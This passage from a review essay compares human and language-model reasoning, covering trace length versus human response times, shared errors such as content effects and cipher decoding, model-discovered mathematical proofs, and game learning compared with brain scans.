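Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that a correlation cannot show whether the tokens help the model answer correctly. If they do, a model that writes less should make more mistakes. The critics ran gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with an adjustable effort setting, on six of the tasks under five conditions, one of which removed the trace. Accuracy barely changed in five of the six tasks. On a set of 12 sums, the model wrote about as much for single-digit addition as for double-digit addition, though people took longer on the double-digit sums. According to Hu and Wang, the critics also pointed to lengthy traces for sums as trivial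 as 2 + 2.

Vankov and colleagues suggest that the correlation comes from training data in which harder problems have longer worked solutions. A model could copy that pattern without needing the extra computation. They cite a precedent from vision research involving Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity during object recognition. When researchers altered the images, they found that the predictions depended largely on the backgrounds rather than the objects.

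De Varda and colleagues replied that trace length is linked to accuracy and follows the main dimensions of difficulty in arithmetic. They place 2 + 2 at the very bottom of the range over which length rises with difficulty. Part of the critics' test is also weak, because a model that already gets everything right cannot improve by writing more. Han-yu Wang notes in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) that reasoning models solve every arithmetic problem in this collection.

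Extra tokens seem to help on hard enough problems. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, ran the smaller gpt-oss-20b at low and high effort on 160 questions about everyday events. Overall accuracy was similar, at 82.5% with low effort and 86.3% with high effort, but on the 52 questions people found hardest, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 69.2%.

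The condition with no trace raises a harder objection. If the model does almost as well without writing anything, it did not need most of those tokens, and their number is a poor measure of the effort the problem required. The number could still rise with human difficulty if the model habitually writes more on problems that people find hard.

A second letter, by Y. Hu, argued that traces may be scaffolding that shapes later text without recording the underlying computation. An experiment described in Quanta Magazine (2026) gives this worry some support, since 30% to 60% of the steps in models' traces had little effect on their answers to maths questions. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace need not be faithful for its length to predict the effort of human thinking. Someone who hears typing through a wall can tell roughly how much is being written, but not what. The reply seems right,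 though it means that a match in length can't be taken to show a match in the steps.

Dujmović made the most general objection, that correlated effort does not imply a shared mechanism. A bird and a car both take longer to reach more distant places, so their travel times correlate, but they move by different mechanisms. De Varda and colleagues replied that the similarity is still a regularity worth explaining. They place it at the level of rational demands, meaning how much effort a sensible solver with limited resources would put into each problem, and do not claim that people and models use the same algorithm.

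Dujmović's analogy fits this answer quite well, because distance explains both the car's and the bird's travel times. If both take longer on longer journeys, we learn only that both cover distance. The analogy also suggests that we can learn how each one travels from where it slows down. A river without a bridge, for example, might add an hour to the car's journey and nothing to the bird's.

Predictions at the level of rational demands differ slightly from "harder problems take longer". A lost chess position, for example, may be very hard to assess but not worth a minute's thought. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) measured how long people thought before moving in more than 12 million online games. Players took longer in positions where extra computation would help more, and stronger players showed this pattern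 more clearly.

### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang tested whether a model's likeness to people depends on its effort setting. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort. Within tasks, the correlations with human response times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 and barely changed between settings. Across tasks, the correlations were 0.893, 0.887 and 0.892. They conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its effort, and that the setting only caps how much it can use.

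Their own check weakens the test because it showed that the effort setting hardly changed the length of the models' traces. On arithmetic, the models wrote almost as many tokens at low effort as at high, and the change was small even on tasks with longer traces. There was therefore little reason to expect the correlation to change. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a post on the philosophy of statistics, gives the relevant principle that agreement with a claim is poor evidence for it if the method had little chance of exposing a flaw. The statistics were also inconclusive, since the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if the setting had no effect on the likeness between models and people as if it had one, and by convention even moderate evidence requires a factor of three.

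Vankov and colleagues compared low, medium and high effort using one of the same models, and their comparison has the same problem. Only the condition that removed the trace was certain to change its length greatly.

Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are more useful, because they look for particular obstacles. They compared pairs of conditions that differ in difficulty for people:

- addition and subtraction
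- sums without a carry and sums with one
- two numbers and three
- one digit and two

Each contrast used problems written in digits and problems written in words. With two models and three effort settings, that made 48 comparisons. The models wrote more on the harder problems in 47 of them, and the other was practically a tie.

Since the three settings produced nearly the same traces, the 48 results are closer to 16 results measured three times. Some of the contrasts are also easy to pass. For example, a sum with a third number takes more tokens just to restate. The carry is a better test because it doesn't make the problem longer (27 + 48 is the same length as 21 + 48). People took reliably longer on sums with a carry when the sums were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. The larger model showed the same pattern, while the smaller model's differences were too weak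 to support a conclusion either way.

That result is hard to explain if models are just wordy, but it doesn't contradict everything in the critics' letter. Hu and Wang counted the direction of each difference and not its size, so a second digit could add effort for a model but much less than it adds for a person, and a set of 12 sums might easily miss that effect.

### What the match owes to training

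Distillation seems to weaken the correlation between the length of a model's reasoning traces and human response times. Hu and Wang report an experiment by Y. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), who compared models trained with reinforcement learning to students trained to imitate those models' traces. The correlation averaged 0.64 for the teachers and 0.34 for the students, although the students still wrote long traces that looked like reasoning.

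This counts against the simplest version of Vankov and colleagues' explanation. If models match people because they were trained on long solutions to hard problems, student models trained on such solutions should match people well. Hu and Wang infer that the match comes from reinforcement learning. But noise could also explain the result, since an imperfect imitator writes too much on some problems and too little on others, which lowers any correlation. A stricter test would start from one pretrained model and train one copy by distillation and another by reinforcement learning.

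Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, studied imitation in its purest form, with no human text at all. They started with random weights and trained a network on 500,000 mazes, each a grid of 30 by 30 cells. With each maze came a record of how A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, had solved it. A* always extends the partial route with the lowest value of

f = g + h,

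where g is the number of steps so far and h is an estimate of the number still to go. The number of operations A* needs gives an exact measure of difficulty, which is rarely available for the problems psychologists use.

On new mazes from the same generator, the network found a valid route 80% of the time, and its traces were roughly as long as those of A*. On mazes from a different generator, the relation between length and difficulty vanished. The network found a valid route across only 5 of 100 grids with no walls, and on some it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how close a problem is to the training data, not how much computation it needs.

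This result may not carry over to reasoning models, because the network had only imitated traces, whereas reasoning models also practise many kinds of problem for reward. A trace that runs on because the procedure has broken down is also a poor measure of effort in any system. But the experiment does expose familiarity as a confound when trace lengths are compared with human response times. People practise common kinds of problem, solve them quickly and publish many short solutions to them. If a model's traces got longer on unfamiliar problems, their lengths would therefore often track human response times, even if the model were insensitive to difficulty itself.

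Models also seem to distribute effort badly by any standard. The Decoder reports that reasoning models can write more on easier problems than on harder ones. Zhang and colleagues trained models on examples in which the thinking time for a two-part problem is about the sum of the times for its parts. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, this reduced the deviation from the expected effort by 40.5% and improved accuracy on all six benchmarks. These gains suggest that reward alone does not teach models to judge effort well.

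### Removing the time it takes to read

Long questions take people longer to read and give models more to restate. To test whether human and model effort are still related after accounting for length, Arthur timed 120 people on abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation for something. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". Participants choose whether, in between, Alec jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone rang during a performance.

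Arthur chose this kind of reasoning because the form of the question reveals little about its difficulty. With syllogisms, a model could have learned that certain patterns of "all", "some" and "not" are hard, and written more whenever one appeared. The two explanations of Alec's day have no such markers, and their lengths differ by at most a word.

Arthur had to control for question length because it correlated at 0.67 with people's response times. Arthur predicted both the response times and the token counts from question length, then correlated what was left over. For seven reasoning models, the remaining correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, similar to the 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for relational reasoning that De Varda and colleagues had found. Even the best model accounted for only about 35% of the variation that was not measurement noise.

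Part of the shortfall comes from variation between runs of the same model. When Arthur ran gpt-oss-20b 25 times with some randomness and averaged the trace lengths, the correlation with human times rose from 0.41 to about 0.55. Human times are already averages over many people, so a single trace is a noisy comparison.

DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, had a correlation of 0.20 when Arthur asked it to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from the same pretrained base, had a correlation of 0.33, but the difference was too small to be reliable with 160 items. So on these stories, much of the likeness may come from what models learn before they are rewarded for reasoning. The absence of formal markers doesn't rule out copying either, because a model can learn from other people's stories what makes an explanation of a story plausible.

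### When to stop

All these comparisons measure which problems take more effort. Han-yu Wang asked how effort differs between successful and failed attempts at the same problem. Two students might both spend longest on the last question of an exam, but one may give up early on questions that go badly while the other keeps writing to the end. Comparing the total time spent on each question could miss that difference.

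Wang reanalysed the data released by de Varda and colleagues, with results from six reasoning models. The table compares the length of successful attempts with that of failed attempts at the same problem, using Wang's separate estimates for people and models, converted into percentages.

| Task | People's successes | Models' successes |
|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | 27% longer than failures | 24% shorter than failures |
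| Intuitive reasoning about short stories | 11% longer (not reliable) | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

On the ARC puzzles, people and models went in opposite directions, but trace length still had a weak positive correlation with human time across those puzzles, from 0.16 to 0.30 in five of the models. People and models also went in opposite directions on intuitive reasoning, where the gap between them was reliable but the human difference alone was not.

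Relational reasoning is the exception, because successes were longer than failures for both people and models. When Wang fitted people and models together on the 58 problems they shared, the models' failures came out longer, as on other tasks. But each model made only five to eight mistakes in relational reasoning, too few to support much of a conclusion.

The ARC result also has limits. The data do not identify participants, so some of the human difference could come from careful people who take longer and succeed more often. Each model attempted each puzzle once, so Wang could compare different models on a puzzle but not several attempts by one model. The models also mostly failed, with DeepSeek-R1 getting 237 of 298 scored puzzles wrong. Newer models might behave differently.

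Among people's failed attempts at ARC puzzles, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people gave up early while others worked hard and still failed. Controlling for the number of edits roughly halved the extra time on successful attempts. The models' failed traces contained more hedging words, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of the same length. On relational reasoning, failed traces were also more repetitive.

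Wang explains the difference with resource rationality, which implies that a solver should continue as long as

E[ V(next state) − V(current state) ] > κ,

where V is the expected value of stopping with the best answer available and κ is the cost of one more step. For a person, κ includes boredom and everything else they could be doing. DeepSeek's rewards for R1-Zero ignored length, so tokens cost almost nothing until the limit, and its scoring formula even favoured long wrong answers over short ones. That could account for some of R1's persistence. It can't be the whole story, because DeepSeek-V3 also wrote more when it was wrong on relational reasoning.

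People and models might therefore follow the same rule for when to stop thinking, but behave differently because the drawbacks of continuing differ. On the ARC puzzles and intuitive reasoning, every model for which Wang had enough data wrote more when it failed than when it succeeded. This is slight evidence that machines are unlike people but like one another, although it concerns only when they stop, and many developers train models in similar ways.

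Wang proposes an experiment that would go further than the effort setting. Researchers would randomly assign the same model and problem to different token budgets, b, and measure

p(correct | do(B = b)),

where "do" means that the experimenter fixes the budget. If accuracy keeps rising with the budget, long failures are the price of a policy that pays off on average. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, the extra tokens are wasted. The experiment would also supply the causal evidence that Vankov and colleagues asked for.

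### Why copying and convergence predict the same match

The carry result and the correlations that survive Arthur's control for length make it likely that people and models respond to some of the same demands. A carry adds a step for any person or model that adds column by column, however they learned the method. The problem itself imposes this requirement, but people and models could meet it in very different ways.

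It also leaves open why people and models are alike in this way. The convergence explanation is that harder problems need more steps whoever solves them, and reward teaches a model to take those steps. The copying explanation is that people write longer solutions to harder problems, and models learned to do the same. Even the carry fits both explanations, because human worked examples spell out "carry the one".

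Comparing models with and without training for reasoning gives only weak evidence about where the match with human effort comes from. On the ARC puzzles, the length of the reasoning models' traces correlated positively with human time, but the length of DeepSeek-V3's output did not. Training for reasoning may have produced a correlation that pretraining had not. But V3 solved only 4.5% of the puzzles, and a model that fails nearly all of them has no good basis for matching its effort to their difficulty.

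Griffiths's argument suggests a test for copying that could help here, which is to check whether a model shows a human trait without the limit that produces it in people. Reciting a 12-digit number backwards strains a person's working memory, whereas a model can reread the digits. If models still wrote long reasoning traces on such problems, without doing any better, they would probably have picked up the habit from people. Short traces would mean that a model's effort depends on how hard the problem is for the model itself.

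Researchers can also study learners that have never processed human text, so any similarity to people cannot have come from human writing. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (2024) compares people's thinking times in a navigation task with those of agents that learn by reinforcement. At each point an agent can move or pause to run through a possible route. The researchers made each agent follow the path a person had taken and measured how likely it was to pause at each step. The paper concludes that the network explains human behaviour, which favours convergence for this simple kind of planning, although the researchers had built in the option to pause and plan.

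## Errors, uneven abilities and new mathematics

Every correct method of subtracting 38 from 52 gives 14, so a pupil who writes 14 could have used any of them. But one who writes 26 has almost certainly taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column, 3 from 5 and 2 from 8, because few other mistakes give that number. A reasoning model that wrote 26 probably followed the same rule, whether it learned the rule from people or arrived at it alone.

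Shared mistakes are less informative when a question has only two possible answers, because everyone who gets it wrong gives the same wrong answer. Researchers then have to check across many questions whether people and models miss the same ones. Even an overlap in missed questions can mislead, because some questions are hard for any solver.

### Believable conclusions

People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call a content effect. Suppose all nurses drink tea, and some people who drink tea own cats. Many people would accept that some nurses must own cats, although the cat owners might all have other jobs. The flaw is obvious if "own cats" becomes "are under five", though the argument has the same form. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment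 in which people accepted invalid arguments 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable.

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems, which no model could have memorised, and gave them to people and to several models of the time, including GPT-3.5. People and every model judged syllogisms more accurately when a valid conclusion was believable or an invalid one was unbelievable. Even among problems of the same type, those that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the models.

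Researchers looked more closely at errors using the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that any card with a D has a 3 on its back. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it, but people often choose D and 3. Both people and models did better when the rule described a realistic situation. But when they made mistakes, people tended to pick the two cards the rule mentions, while models more often picked a card like F, which cannot break the rule. There are six ways to choose two cards, so this difference is more informative than agreement on a choice between "valid" and "invalid", though it depended partly on how the researchers scored the models' answers.

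Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the content effect, which correspond to copying and convergence. Models may have learned bad arguments from the people who made them. Or people and models may both rely on belief because it usually helps. Suppose a reasoner's own check of an argument is right 70% of the time, and 80% of the arguments it meets with believable conclusions are valid. When the check finds such an argument invalid, the chance that it is valid after all is

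0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

so the reasoner does better to ignore the check and trust the conclusion. A psychologist who pairs believable conclusions with invalid arguments half of the time turns this sensible habit into a source of error. Any fallible reasoner could acquire the habit, with or without human examples. Lampinen and colleagues suggest altering models' training data and objectives to find out what produces the effect.

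### Mistakes that later models stopped making

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave people and ten OpenAI models 150 puzzles designed to prompt a tempting wrong answer. In one puzzle, the number of bats in a cave doubles every day, and the cave is full after 60 days. It is half full after 59 days, but many people answer 30.

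| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| People | 38% | 55% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest models rarely gave the tempting answer, because most of their replies missed the point of the question. As models grew, they first became more like people, then made this mistake more often than people do, and finally stopped making it. Written reasoning explains only part of that last change, because ChatGPT-4 gave the tempting answer just 10% of the time even when the researchers told it to answer without writing out its reasoning.

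Practice on similar puzzles could explain more. GPT-3-davinci-003 improved from 12% to 92% on the doubling puzzles after seeing seven solved examples. But subtracting one from the number of days solves every puzzle of that type, so the model may have learned to do that without learning anything about doubling.

The disappearance of these errors shows that a model can learn from human text without keeping a common human error. The model could still be copying people, though. Some people on the internet fall for such puzzles and others explain the catch, and a better model could have learned to imitate the second group.

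### Changing one word

More recent evidence of likeness comes from questions about everyday events. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked 142 people and 46 models to fill a blank with one of two options. In one question, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the painting is now either north or south of Ali. The painting is still north of Ali, but people got questions like this right only 58% of the time. They were right 64% of the time when the question used a distant place such as Chicago instead of a nearby object.

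The 433 questions covered 11 categories, each with questions about an event's outcome and questions about its cause. Across the resulting 22 groups, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly Gemma-4-12B, a Google model, favoured the right option. Agreement on individual questions within a group was only moderate. A second sample of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when a question came back, and wrote justifications for them, so inattention doesn't explain the human errors. Simple measures of how common the wording was couldn't account for the match between people and the model either.

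Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the source of the likeness inside the models. They examined attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another. They ran a model on a question, replaced one head's activity with its activity on a slightly different question, and measured

Δ = LD(original) − LD(original with the replacement),

where LD is how strongly the model favours the right option over the wrong one. A head was sensitive to content if changing "painting" to "mountain" had a large effect, and sensitive to the abstract relation if changing "north" to "south" did. Switching off the most content-sensitive heads quickly made the model less like people. Switching off the most relation-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The same pattern appeared in pooled results from 15 models.

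The researchers conclude that both people and models rely heavily on matching patterns in everyday reasoning. But the evidence about how this works covers only the models, since nobody can switch off parts of a person's mind in the same way. The content-sensitive heads also tended to be in earlier layers, where damage can disrupt everything the network computes afterwards, and the researchers did not match the random heads by layer.

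Some of the human "errors" may also be reasonable readings of a story. When Ali turned on the stove while coffee was on the table, 79% of people said the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same about stew. Perhaps they assumed Ali was about to heat the stew. A model trained on human stories could easily learn to make the same assumption.

The best models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, also matched the human pattern less closely. They answered 90% and 87% of the questions correctly, compared with 71% for people. As with the bat puzzle, models became less human-like once they stopped making the mistakes people make.

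### Answers that sound likely

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay here" becomes "fgnl urer", and the decoding procedure is the same for every message. The linguist Tom McCoy and colleagues nevertheless reported in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was unlikely. GPT-4's errors often made the text more familiar. In one case, it produced the saying "We are what we repeatedly do" instead of the actual message.

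McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from how models learn. A network trained to predict text should do better when the answer is itself probable text, even if the task has nothing to do with prediction. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) explain in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* that ciphers also let researchers separate the effects of difficulty and familiarity. A larger shift takes more steps, but a shift of 13 is especially common online, where people use it to hide spoilers.

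In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview to see whether rewarding correct reasoning removes the effect. The model decoded 92% of the likeliest messages and 47% of the least likely. It did much better than GPT-4 on both, but the gap remained. When the message was very likely, it handled shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well, but when the message was less likely, it did worse with 12, the rarer shift. It was almost perfect at making acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more tokens for the second letters, the rarer task.

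This sensitivity need not be alien at the level of the algorithm. A decoder that sometimes misreads a letter should follow Bayes' rule,

p(message | cipher) ∝ p(cipher | message) × p(message),

which favours likely messages for the same reason that a fallible reasoner should favour believable conclusions. People do something similar when they read past a misprint. The o1 study had no human participants, so it shows that the model departs from the procedure but not how far it departs from people. A person working with pen and paper would probably be less affected by the wording, because decoding one letter at a time leaves little room for guessing.

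No similar cipher test of a current model seems to have appeared, but McCoy's later work bears on how to interpret the errors. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether networks internally represent items and their positions, as a written formula does. They approximated a network's internal activity E with

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

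Here fᵢ is a list of numbers for an item, such as the word "clever", and rᵢ is a list for its role, such as describing the subject of the sentence. The symbol ⊗ combines the two lists, and W and b convert the total into the network's own format. When the researchers replaced the network's activity with this approximation, its behaviour hardly changed. The method worked on small networks and seven language models. When they edited a representation so that "clever" described the lawyer instead of the doctor, the network behaved as if it had received a sentence about a clever lawyer.

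Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) appears to cover this study. McCoy compares symbolic structure in a model to a pointillist painting, whose dots form a picture only from a distance. A model may therefore represent exactly which letter is in which position and still write a more probable word than the correct one. If so, the cipher errors don't show that it lacks symbolic structure.

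### Gathering evidence and using it

A person and a model might draw conclusions in similar ways but differ in how they look for evidence. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated these abilities with a game. Of four buttons, one shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds, with some of them blocked at times, and then names the biased one. Each button starts with a 25% chance of being biased. If button A shows red, its chance rises to

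0.25 × 0.9 / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.375,

and a green on the next press would reduce it to about 0.11. The best strategy is always to press the available button with the highest chance, and to name the likeliest one at the end. This wins 67.8% of games. People won about 61%, roughly the same as the best model.

For each player, the researchers calculated how often the best possible conclusion from that player's own presses would have won. The gap between this rate and 67.8% measures how badly the player gathered evidence, and the gap between this rate and the player's actual win rate measures how badly the player used it. In eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor use by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the loss from poor gathering by only 3.0. Several models used evidence at least as well as people did, but all of them were worse at gathering it. They had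 enough time to think while gathering evidence. For example, gpt-oss-20b wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens in the pressing rounds and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final answer.

Guiomar and colleagues also estimated each player's strategy, including how quickly old evidence loses influence. They report that extended reasoning made models' strategies for using evidence more like people's. But people already play fairly close to the best strategy, so a model that improves is likely to become more like them whatever algorithm it uses. Finding that people and models depart from the best strategy in the same way, for example by forgetting early presses at the same rate, would be better evidence of a similar algorithm.

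One possible reason models are weak at gathering evidence is that most text and exam-style problems present evidence someone else has already chosen. The gap between people and models is even larger on tests that require careful looking. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual questions, such as counting loops in a tangle, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. These failures may come from how models take in images rather than how they reason.

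The six models in that exam mostly got different questions right. A few lucky guesses could produce that pattern, since GPT-5.5 got only nine questions right and Fable 5 only three, so it is weak evidence that machines differ from one another as well as from people. Errors on Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday questions were much more consistent across models, perhaps because the models had learned from similar text.

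### Proofs that no person had written

The mathematical results of 2026 are a different kind of evidence, because the models found answers that no person had and so could not have copied them. One result concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps by the standard method. Many researchers believed that nobody could lower either exponent.

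*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents for 3SUM and APSP to 1.9992 and 2.9995, building on a proof by an internal Anthropic model. On a list of a million numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM would save only about 1% of the steps, even if all else were equal. The result is interesting because it refutes the belief that the exponents could not be lowered below 2 and 3. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a note from two years earlier in which the author shared that belief, partly because so many people had tried and failed to find a faster method.

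Specialists had less reason to be surprised by the method. It adapts Don Coppersmith's 1982 algorithm for multiplying matrices so that it does only the work needed for certain entries of the result. Vassilevska Williams had suggested this approach to students years before, and one of them had tried it on several starting formulas without success. Those attempts seem to have remained unpublished, so the model probably did not copy them. But it could have learned from the same published papers as the researchers, so the two seem to have converged on the same next step from a shared human starting point.

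The model's own proof was hard to follow. It rederived results it could have cited and used more algebra than it needed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams rewrote it for human readers and strengthened it, for instance by removing its reliance on random choices.

Readers had more trouble with the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of 372 results that OpenAI released in October. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding even slightly better approximations than a standard method gives is as hard as some of the hardest known problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, said "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics", and complained that the proof named earlier work without explaining its relevance. Aaronson (2026), who quotes her in *The Mathocalypse*, adds that people had understood almost none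 of the released proofs. But he was writing the day after the release, and experts can also take months to understand difficult human proofs.

The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved kind of transformation, must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. A rotation of ordinary space, for instance, maps the line along its axis into itself. For decades, the problem remained open for infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, where lengths and angles work much as in ordinary geometry. In December 2026, Anthropic published a counterexample by an internal Claude model. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research"), reports that the proof is only five pages long and passed a computer check.

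*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes the operator as a stack of tiny shifting blocks. The auditors repeated the check with three independent programs and confirmed that the formal statement matched the original problem. The goal was not new, since mathematicians had already built counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class of spaces. Specialists do not yet seem to have published a comparison of the methods.

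Both this proof and the one for the Unique Games Conjecture passed a check in Lean, a system that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Models and mathematicians therefore meet the same standard of validity, but this is weak evidence that they think alike, because people chose the rules and would not have counted a proof that broke them. People can also learn and teach such results once someone has explained them, as grandmasters did with some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess concepts.

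A finished proof shows little about the search that produced it, because it leaves out the failed attempts, as a textbook proof does when it begins with δ = ε/3. A mathematician's hunch, a trial of thousands of variations and a method no person uses could all lead to the same five pages. A record of what the model tried on 3SUM would be more useful, because researchers could compare it with the student's notes to see whether both tried the same formulas first and gave up on them for the same reasons.

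## Learning unfamiliar games, with brain scans for comparison

A recording of someone learning a game preserves every failed attempt, which a finished proof leaves out. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared people and reasoning models as they learned the same video games, then used the models' internal activity to predict the people's brain activity.

### Games with hidden rules

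The scans came from an experiment published in 2023, in which 32 adults each learned six games while in a scanner. Each game takes place on a grid, its objects are coloured squares, and players have to find out what the objects do. In Bait, the player must fetch a key and reach a door without touching a hole, and can fill holes by pushing boxes into them. In Chase, a fleeing bird turns into a carcass when the player touches it, and if another bird touches the carcass, the carcass becomes a predator that hunts the player. Each game has nine levels, and later ones add new rules, so players have to keep learning. People had 60 seconds on each level and then moved on, whether or not they had won.

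Botos and colleagues tested five Qwen models and three DeepSeek models. A program described each object's colour and position in text, along with the score and what the player was carrying. The model reasoned and then chose a move, and its earlier reasoning stayed in its context. The prompt explained grid games in general and gave hints about finding rules.

In one run with a barer prompt, DeepSeek V3.2 first had to work out which object it controlled. It chose "up", the dark blue object moved up, and it concluded that this object was the player. Later a gold object killed the player, and the model wrote that gold "might be a treasure, but it killed us". The researchers used colour names to hide what the objects were, so the model almost certainly got the idea that gold might be treasure from human text.

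Three other agents played the games for comparison with the reasoning models. DDQN and EfficientZero are reinforcement learning agents that started with random weights and learned only from these games. DDQN learns which moves lead to reward, while EfficientZero also learns to predict what its moves will do and searches ahead. EMPA is a Bayesian agent that infers the rules of the game. For example, if an object vanishes when the player touches it, EMPA raises the probability of rules under which touching that object makes it vanish. It then plans by simulating the game under the most likely rules. EMPA has a large advantage because its designers built in the kinds of rules that are possible.

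### Finding a way to win, and repeating it

The main behavioural measure was how many steps a player took to win a level for the first time. To compare a model's spread of discovery times with the human one, the researchers used a distance that amounts to

D = ∫₀¹ |log M(u) − log H(u)| du.

Here H(u) is the number of steps by which people had achieved a fraction u of their first wins, and M(u) is the same for the model. If the logarithms are natural, as the step counts suggest, a model that always took twice as long as people would score 0.69. The reasoning model closest to people, DeepSeek V4-Pro, scored 0.28, which corresponds to a typical factor of about 1.3. DDQN scored 3.07, a factor of more than 20.

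| Player | Distance from human discovery times | Levels solved | Median steps to win a solved level again |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 75% | 32 |
| Reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 11% to 65% | 45 to 88 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 64% | 34 |
| DDQN | 3.07 | 28% | 189 |
| EfficientZero | 3.22, including practice levels | – | 40 |

The distance includes only levels that a player solved. This can make a weak player seem more human-like than it is, because a model that fails every hard level is measured only on its quick wins. DeepSeek V4-Flash solved 59% of levels, more than all but one of the other models, but its discovery times were the least human-like of the eight. The time limit also excluded people's slowest discoveries, while DDQN and EfficientZero could practise for far longer.

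The solve rates are also hard to compare. Models had to win a level twice in a row before moving on, so a model stuck on the second level never tried the remaining seven. An appendix reports solve rates of 50% to 87% for the models and 76% for people, apparently leaving out levels a model never reached. By that measure, four of the eight models did better than people.

A clearer difference appeared after the first win. People usually won again in fewer steps, but some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even when their own traces had described a shorter one. For example, a model might go to the door, then to the key and back to the door, after writing that it could go to the key first. This is possibly because the winning moves were still in the model's context, and a network trained to continue text can easily repeat a sequence it has just processed. This repetition was less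 common in larger Qwen models and almost absent in DeepSeek's, so it can't be a general law of machine reasoning.

Written reasoning helped most models play. When Botos and colleagues switched it off and left only observations and moves in the context, the models solved between 13% and 31% of levels. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 65% to 18%. The smallest Qwen model, which had solved 11% with reasoning, did slightly better without it.

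### Predicting a scan from a network's activity

Functional MRI divides the brain into thousands of small cubes called voxels and tracks changes in blood oxygen in each one. These changes follow the activity of brain cells. An encoding model predicts the signal in each voxel from a network's internal activity. The probes that researchers used on AlphaZero work in much the same way, but they predict chess concepts instead of voxel signals.

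Botos and colleagues gave each language model a text version of what a person had faced at each moment of play. They recorded the network's activity just before it would have started writing. If x(t) is the list of numbers describing that activity at scan t, the predicted signal is

ŷ(t) = w₂·x(t−2) + w₃·x(t−3) + w₄·x(t−4) + w₅·x(t−5).

Scans were taken every two seconds, and the formula predicts each one from the network's numbers 4 to 10 seconds earlier, because blood responds slowly. The researchers fitted the weights w on two thirds of the levels and predicted the signal on the rest. Suppose one number in the network rises whenever an enemy is near, and so does the signal in some voxel. The fit will give that number a large weight, even though the network and the person may use the information in completely different ways.

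The score is the correlation r between the predicted and measured signals. The researchers included button presses, the game and level, and the time elapsed as separate predictors, to avoid crediting a network for these simpler causes. The best reasoning models reached about 0.07 to 0.10 in visual areas, while the best rival stayed below 0.015. The advantage was proportionally similar in frontal, parietal and motor areas, where all scores were lower. In the three Qwen models they checked, the trained network scored 6.4 to 6.9 times as high as an untrained network of the same design. The brain results cover 21 of the 32 people and seven of the eight models.

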